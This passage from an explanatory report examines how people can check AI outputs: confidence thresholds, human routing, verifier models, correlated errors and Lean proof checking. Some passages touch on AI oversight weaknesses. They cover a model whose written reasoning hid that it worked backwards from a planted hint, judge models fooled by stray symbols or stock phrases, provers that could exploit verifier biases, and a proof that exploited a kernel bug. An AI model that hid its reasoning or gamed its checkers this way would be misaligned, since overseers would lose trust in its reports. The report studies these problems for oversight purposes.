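Saeed and colleagues also tested whether thresholds kept error rates within a 10% target when models chose from lists of options, such as possible topics for a message. In 27 tests on altered tasks, conformal lists exceeded the target 14 times with the smaller model and 9 times with the larger. A trained risk score with a certified threshold exceeded it 5 and 3 times, partly because it answered fewer questions. The smaller model answered 38% of questions with the risk score and 54% with conformal lists, while the larger answered 56% and 74%. Certification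 wasn't enough without a good score, since the smaller model exceeded the target 15 times when the same procedure used its highest option probability.

On two of the altered tasks, 30–60% of the smaller model's most confident decisions (the top 5%) were wrong. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every choice was wrong. The certified system with the trained score still answered 64% of these questions with the smaller model and 83% with the larger.

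They conclude that no such guarantee is possible for a change the system has not encountered. This matters most for problems with a new structure, because certifying a threshold requires labeled examples of the problem, and nobody has any yet.

### Sending doubtful questions to people

A natural use of confidence is to let the AI answer when it is sure and a person answer when it isn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, questions about long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each item 20 times. About 420 people, recruited online and not chosen for subject expertise, together gave three to five answers per item.

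Xu and colleagues excluded one source on which the AI was nearly perfect, used 40% of the remaining items to set thresholds, and tested on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the AI alone. The study was far too small for anyone to distinguish such a gain from chance.

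The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier study of fact-checking, notes that combining judgments works when people and AI make different errors. Xu and colleagues report that the combination in that study was right 89.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI alone, but that its human raters were also much closer to the AI in accuracy, at 80.6%.

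The model's confidence scores could not be used to identify the 8.9%. To route an item well, a system has to estimate both whether the AI is likely to be wrong and whether a person is likely to be right. On 191 items chosen because the model was least confident, its scores separated its right and wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but these items were hard for people too. On the deception items, where people's errors differed more from the AI's, every confidence measure tested had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. In one set of those conversations, people noticed an assistant coaxing a user to find someone's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. A routing rule based on the type of threat might have worked there, but one based on confidence could not.

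The study's most encouraging result was on 122 of the low-confidence items. Individuals working alone were right 28.4% of the time, but 38.3% of the time when they first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. That was just above the AI's own 37.7%, a difference of two answers out of 366.

| Low-confidence items | People alone | People shown two AI answers | Gain |
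|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points, not statistically significant |

About two thirds of the overall gain came from items the AI already had right. People improved mostly by adopting its correct suggestions, but they also adopted 61% of its wrong ones. An organisation that used the AI's answers alone would have done about as well without paying anyone. Specialists might do better than these participants, particularly on the science questions, and a different model might make different errors.

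### What the written reasoning adds

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning shows when its answer is doubtful. The study mapped which earlier steps logically support each later step, then measured how much the model's predictions relied on those steps and how much on other text it had written. The more a model relied on the other text, the less faithfully its written reasoning reflected how it reached the answer. Unfaithful reasoning consistently went with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but its link with wrong answers was weak or inconsistent. Checking for unfaithful reasoning therefore probably adds little warning beyond the uncertainty already measured by signals that take less computation.

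The individual steps a model writes down are an unreliable sign of whether its answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model given a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4. A tidy derivation may therefore hide a guess. The paper also describes models that write down a mistaken step, correct it internally without mentioning the correction, and reach the right answer, so a visible mistake doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The length of the reasoning is a poor guide too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

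*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an argument that a model's account can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since the model may leave out an influence because it has limited room to write. This distinction matters for judging the model, but a physician reading the account still lacks the omitted information.

The change in a model's confidence as it reasons gives some indication of whether its answer is right. Finlay and colleagues measured their smaller model's confidence before and after reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. On average, confidence rose by 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. A drop is therefore a reason to check the answer again, but with a difference of under nine points, this signal will miss many errors.

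A reader can also test the reasons a model gives. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that changes the factor presented as decisive and repeats the question. If a model attributes a low metformin dose to poor kidney function, a pharmacist can ask again with healthy kidneys. If the dose stays the same, that suggests kidney function wasn't the real reason. Even if the dose changes, which would support the explanation, the original dose could still be wrong.

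### Using confidence to order the queue

Confidence is most useful for deciding what to review first, which requires only a rough ranking. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones, so reviewing all 1,000 outputs reduces the errors from 40 to about 35. If the reviewer sees only system B's 100 least confident outputs, about 23 errors remain, because those include most of the wrong outputs and few right ones to spoil. With system A's scores, reviewing 100 outputs would leave almost 40 errors.

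Real reviewers would probably do worse on the doubtful cases, as Xu and colleagues' participants did. But they can also make more mistakes there and still help. Of these 100 answers, 69 are right and 31 are wrong, so review helps if the reviewer is more than about 2.2 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. For the whole set, that threshold was 24.

The reviewer should also check a random sample of the confident answers, especially after the tasks change, to find out whether the ranking still works. Consequential outputs need a check even when their scores are high. If system B's answers were prescriptions and a hospital issued the 900 confident ones without review, nine patients would get a wrong prescription with a 99% confidence score.

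## When can one AI model check another's work?

Pharmacists may not have time to read every high-confidence answer from an AI system, but a second AI model can read them all in minutes. Researchers call anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer a verifier. They have tested language models as verifiers mostly on mathematics, science questions and code, where it is easiest to tell whether an answer is correct.

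### Why judging can be easier than solving

Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Many mathematics problems are similar, since a reader can put a proposed answer back into the equation. Factual claims can't be checked this way, so a model has to know the maximum dose to judge whether a stated one is right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that having a model check answers helped more on logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about general or specialist knowledge.

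Models can still recognise some facts that they cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. Lu and colleagues may not have seen this advantage because their knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so the solver was already picking the answer from a list. Models can also recognise outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. A model that has read both old and new dosing guidance might therefore approve either dose.

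A verifier also needs the relevant context. If it saw the toddler's antibiotic dose but not the flow of her dialysis machine, it could not tell that the dose was too low. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of context on 48 solutions to olympiad problems with deliberately planted subtle errors. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best scored only 0.53 without them. Outside competitions, a verifier usually has no reference solution.

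### Verifier gain

A verifier's accuracy doesn't show how much it helps. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also 90% accurate, and useless. Lu and colleagues instead measure verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision of accepted answers − accuracy of the solver

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so precision is 54/66, or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If the verifier shares many of the solver's errors, it might accept 70% of the wrong answers. It would then accept 54 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so precision would be 54/82, or 66%, and the gain would fall to 6 points.

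*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of published results, gives acceptance rates for real verifiers, including a small reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a language model that judged competition mathematics. The table applies these two verifiers' rates to the same imaginary solver.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of all answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
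|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with separate errors | 90% | 30% | 66% | 82% | 22 points |
| Example with shared errors | 90% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 6 points |
| Language model as judge | 84% | 34% | 64% | 79% | 19 points |
| Reward model | 61% | 2% | 37% | 98% | 38 points |

The reward model has the largest gain, but it rejects 24 of the solver's 60 right answers. Its 2% rate probably makes it look better than it is, because researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting right ones. Programs that current models write to do the checking also err toward rejecting solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), programs by 19 models rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra came first overall.

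Gain also depends on what happens to rejected answers. Lu and colleagues had solvers retry, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted an answer, and verifier gain predicted the improvement well across 144 pairs of models. But retrying cannot help on questions that the solver always gets wrong. If the solver in the example always gets the same 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong, retrying ends with a wrong answer accepted on each of the 40, and accuracy stays at 60%. Withholding the rejected answers would keep precision at 82%. For consequential outputs, sending a rejected answer to a person is therefore safer than sending it back to the solver.

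### Checking its own work

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. The models came from seven families (series of related models, such as Qwen3). In the main comparisons, 21 models judged their own answers, those from the rest of their family, and those from other families. For the strongest models, the gains from checking were largest for answers from other families, smaller for answers from the same family, and close to zero for their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging other families' answers, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

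One likely reason a further self-check found little is that strong models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. Models also accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026), in *TCS-BENCH*, ran a proof-writing system on 300 theorems from computer science papers, once with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two runs proved 54% and 55% of them. The second model then critiqued the first model's proof eight times, and the system submitted the second model's proof instead if at most four critiques approved the first. This raised the success rate to 71%, close to the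 72.3% that perfect choices between the two proofs would have achieved. For 107 theorems, exactly one of the two proofs was right, and the system picked it 103 times.

By contrast, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated judgments were unanimous 93% of the time, so repeating the self-check rarely raised a doubt. Both models come from Google, which suggests that a useful checker can come from the same developer. An AI grader produced all these scores. It had the published proofs for comparison and agreed with human experts on over 90% of a test set, but it was also a Gemini model and could miss some of the same errors as the critic.

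### Subtle errors in long arguments

A long proof can fail at a single step, and the verifier has to find it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. The study then tested 29 verifiers. Each verifier's score was the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

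GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83% and Claude Sonnet 4 71%. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, scored 54%, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of wrong ones. Most weak verifiers failed in the same way, by approving nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. A fairly strong open verifier passed the step, but the human graders caught the error.

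Better solvers also make mistakes that are harder to find. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily and Gemini's least easily. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same general pattern. A catch rate that a hospital measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's, even with the same verifier.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that verifying is usually easier than solving, because models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence, since a verifier that accepted every step would match the solver's share exactly. Their advice on effort is more useful. Longer reasoning raised one small model's score on a related measure from 60 to 71 out of 100, while a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments hardly changed it.

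Newer models still make mistakes at this task. In *LeanPRM* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every step correctly in only 72–80% of proofs. Breaking the work into smaller pieces helps. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly cleared an olympiad proof or found its first mistake 72% of the time, and 81% of the time when a system split the proof into small inferences and added evidence from a proof checker. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote those proofs, so their errors were probably easier to find than a current model's.

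### Is a different reviewer better, or just a stronger one?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7%. Only 35 of those 85 errors turned up in both reviews.

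This doesn't establish that the difference between the models caused the improvement. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in one review and Claude found 56, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a weaker outside model is not clearly better than having a strong model review itself.

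The evidence is also limited. Song is the only author, all 30 items are in Korean, and the main figures come from one of the better sets of runs. Other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and it could credit a comment that pointed to the right line but didn't identify the error. Even if the 56.7% figure is accurate, two capable reviewers together missed 65 of the 150 errors.

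### When models make the same mistakes

If the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews in that experiment had missed errors independently, they should have found about 96 between them. They found 85, which fits with some errors being hard for both models to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or use the same design, and when they are individually more accurate. Song cites its finding that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

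*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Better models may therefore not be better at checking one another, because although a stronger verifier knows more, the errors it misses are increasingly the ones the solver makes.

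Large panels don't solve the problem. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A unanimous panel can look like overwhelming evidence and still be wrong, so whoever relies on one should first measure how often its members fail together on similar tasks.

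### Choosing among many candidates

Developers often have a model write many answers and submit the one that a verifier scores highest, a method called best-of-N. It can work very well with a proof checker or a good set of tests. With a soft verifier, generating more answers also raises the chance that a wrong one will pass.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the chance that the submitted answer is right approaches the figure that Bayes' rule gives for a single accepted answer. For the verifier in the first example, that figure is 82% when the solver is right 60% of the time, but 3% on a hard question that the solver gets right 1% of the time. 100 attempts at the hard question have a 63% chance of including at least one right answer, but the verifier will also pass about 30 wrong ones. This helps explain why, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), right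 answers kept appearing as the number of samples grew, but the methods for picking them out stopped improving before 100 samples.

The best number of samples therefore depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculated that if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best number for almost every model tested was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all with that verifier.

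Picking the highest-scoring answer makes matters worse, because a score reflects both the answer's quality and the verifier's error, so the top candidate tends to be one that the verifier overrates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrated this with small programs and a simple verifier that judged only their surface features. As the number of candidates grew to 2,048, the verifier's scores for its choices kept rising, but their real quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When programs were chosen by running them, quality reached 0.83. In a larger version of the experiment, quality under the simple verifier levelled off instead of falling.

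They also tried language models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for standard coding problems, and a judge picked one without running any of them. When Haiku was also the judge, its picks earned 84% of the score that choosing by real tests would have earned with two candidates, and 73% with 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A better judge can choose among more candidates before its picks fall further behind those made with real tests, at least on fairly easy problems.

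None of this required an attempt to deceive the judge. When Reddy M and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of the code worked. But among 32 ordinary attempts at a problem, the judge's score for the most overrated program was on average 0.53 above its test score. Deliberate tricks can also fool a judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which stray symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, compared with only 15% for GPT-4o.

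### Making the solver defend its answer

A verifier can question the model that wrote an answer instead of just reading the answer once. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) call their version prover-verifier deliberation. The prover gives an answer and three to five separate claims that support it. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the least convincing claim. If challenged, the prover must defend the claim or change its answer. The exchange lasts at most 12 turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

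The method is based on interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier can test a powerful prover because checking each reply is easier than finding the whole proof. Two language models questioning each other lack the mathematical guarantees of those proofs, so Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects.

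| Test | Prover and verifier | Share accepted | Right among accepted | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 98% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41% | 37% |
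| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59% | 31% |

On the science questions, Haiku, the smaller verifier, separated good answers from doubtful ones. On the harder test, the answers it approved were less likely to be right than those it didn't. Testing the pair only on the science questions would not have revealed this. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

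Sampling one model several times and checking whether its answers agree is a strong alternative to deliberation with a second model. Eight samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 all agreed on 72% of the science questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Deliberation with Haiku was less precise but needed only about three model calls instead of eight. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. Both gave high confidence on 107 questions, and 96% of those answers were right.

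In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using a system that rewrites an answer as separate steps and has models certify them. Certification raised precision by 31 points on GPQA and 46 points on competition mathematics, but the system answered only 35% and 21% of attempts, respectively. When both methods answered the same share of attempts and used similar amounts of computation, precision was 87.6% for certification and 82.9% for agreement among samples. The true difference could plausibly range from 8 points in favour of agreement to 18 points in favour of certification.

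Deliberation also assumes that the prover is defending its honest best answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that a verifier needs more than good average performance, because a prover could exploit the verifier's systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Under the paper's protocol, a model can serve as the verifier only if there is a known limit on how often it accepts a false claim, whatever the prover tries. Nobody has established such a limit for any of the pairs in the table.

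## When is a passed check enough for a new problem in a familiar field?

Some problems have answers that can be checked without using a language model as the verifier, which is useful because nobody knows how often such a verifier will pass a false claim. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number set as a public challenge. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Anyone can check the result without trusting Claude, Weis or the software by multiplying the two factors, which takes a laptop well under a second.

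When a check almost never passes a wrong answer, the system's record hardly matters. Suppose a model gets only one hard problem in ten right. If an answer passes the check from the earlier examples, which passes a fifth of wrong answers, the chance that it is right rises to about 35%. If it passes a check that accepts every right answer and only one wrong answer in 10,000, the chance rises to 99.9%.

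Even a check as simple as multiplication needs an exact specification. A program that tested only whether two numbers multiply to RSA-896 would accept 1 and RSA-896 itself, so the specification must also require both factors to be greater than 1.

### From proofs to laboratory tests

RSA-896 was a new problem in a familiar field, because nobody had factored that number but the methods were well known. Many such problems have an automatic or physical check, though passing it is much weaker evidence in some cases than in others.

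A passed check is almost as conclusive for a machine-checked proof as it is for multiplication. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis held that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. Testing could not refute it, because a program that is fast on every puzzle tried might still be slow on larger ones, whereas a proof covers every size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

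Proofs about software are just as rigorous but often cover only part of what users care about. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size, though a program that meets this standard can still return the wrong result.

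An ordinary test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose a program should turn a child's weight into a daily dose at 100 mg per kilogram, and its tests use weights of 10, 20 and 40 kg. One that stored those three answers and returned 0 mg for every other weight would pass. Real test suites have similar gaps. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites a standard coding benchmark on which a substantial share of the solutions previously counted as correct failed when researchers made the tests more thorough.

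The check for a new protein is an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to their targets. According to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), only about one design in nine did so, so an untested design is only a candidate.

Experiments also produce errors. If a laboratory test detected 95% of the designs that bind but also gave a positive result for 5% of those that don't, about 30% of its positives would be false. A second, independent test would remove most of those false positives, but neither test would show that the protein was safe to put in a patient.

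### How a proof checker works

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013 and credits it with easing a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result they build on. A person or AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's exact notation. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference in the proof against a fixed set of logical rules.

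A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*. So *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. Each step follows from the definition of "even" or a rule of arithmetic. If an AI system wrote 2*mn* in place of 2(*m* + *n*), no rule would justify that step, so the kernel would reject the proof.

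The search for a proof therefore doesn't have to be reliable. A model may guess, copy or try thousands of dead ends, and a correctly working kernel will still reject any invalid proof. With a soft verifier, every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

A proof checker also reduces how much a person has to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release from August 2026 with 249 pages of mathematics and a Lean proof for each of its ten results. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can read the formal statements and the definitions they use, and let Lean's kernel check the proofs.

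But the kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

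de Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since the false proof had to get past two different bugs, but that users need current versions. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is less impressed, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. The Collatz case doesn't settle the dispute. The second checker failed, but its developers had already fixed the relevant bug.

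Lean's developers have since added stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision, along with a proof that whatever the kernel accepts is consistent with standard set theory. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two are not completely independent, and a bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors. A second version, in another programming language, is meant to guard against such a bug. Mathematicians used con-leche to recheck an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner, who supervised the work, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

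### What a person still has to read

A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right but uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. An AI system asked to settle it could return a valid proof that it is false, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

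A Lean expert would spot that mistake at once, but some statements are much harder to read. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. An AI from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false. But the proof doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

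At the other extreme, OpenAI's October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the function's definition from Lean's main library, which leaves "little room for rigging".

A person also has to look for extra assumptions. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that fills a gap in an unfinished proof, and a user can add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. These are easy to find because a command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An assumption in the theorem's own statement is easier to miss. Suppose a hospital has a proof that its prescribing software never exceeds the safe metformin dose "for every patient whose kidney function is on file". Lean's kernel would accept the proof, but the proof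 doesn't cover patients with no kidney test on file.

Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one condition at a time and rerunning the check. If the hospital halved the dose limit and the proof still passed, the limit probably had no effect on what was proved.

A passed check also isn't enough if the property it tests leaves out something that matters. For example, software that always prescribes 0 mg would pass a check that it never exceeds a maximum dose. Someone who knows what the software is for has to add that it must also prescribe enough of the drug to work, and define "enough."

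### When the theorem is right but the written argument isn't

An AI system often writes an argument in ordinary language and then translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why the written argument can be wrong even when the Lean version passes. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a wrong proof of it. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked the model to translate this proof, it returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

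Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written paper needs bounds on four more derivatives of a function than it controls, but the matching Lean estimate needs five, so it is weaker. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The Lean code is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate in another paper has to check it separately.

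They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose correctly, so an AI translator followed by an AI checker can't guarantee that every translation is faithful. This is a worst-case result, and a reader can still compare one statement with its translation.

Mismatches turn up in smaller projects too. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of the website Artificial Wasteland, after reading Xena's post, reviewed the 26 Lean files behind their own published results. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. For proofs like these, misdescribing the result seems to be a much bigger practical risk than a kernel error.

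### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematical problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and the company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten. If a result has a complete Lean proof of the right statement, readers don't need the model's reasoning to know that the theorem is true. Without such a proof, they have to rely on the written argument.

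About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Xena's count. Eigner and colleagues give the repository's own figure, which is about 42% of main results. They also quote the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A paper's Lean code does not always prove its main result. Among 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38, or 13%, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and the files may have been unfinished when the company released them. As of November 12, people had not systematically checked the remaining statements, although Xena had no reason to expect failures.

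On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A complete Lean proof could not have contained the false step, but the model might have corrected it in Lean and left the mistake in the paper.

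OpenAI repaired 14 other manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics. The three withdrawn papers are less than 1% of the roughly 400 without Lean code, but experts could not have read them all in one day, so the true error rate could be higher.

The withdrawals also show how errors spread when results depend on one another. Another paper in the release shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed by October 10. A reader who checked all 62 pages would still have to check those two results.

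### Who has to understand the result?

Lean can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody understands the proof, but conferences have other reasons to want authors who understand their work. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, the conference limits authors to five submissions, makes these public under their names, and requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

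A video won't reveal a subtle mistake in a long proof, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. But someone who can explain what a theorem says and why each condition is there is also well placed to notice that the Lean version includes 0 or assumes too much. A proof checker can't catch these errors, so the STOC rules complement it.

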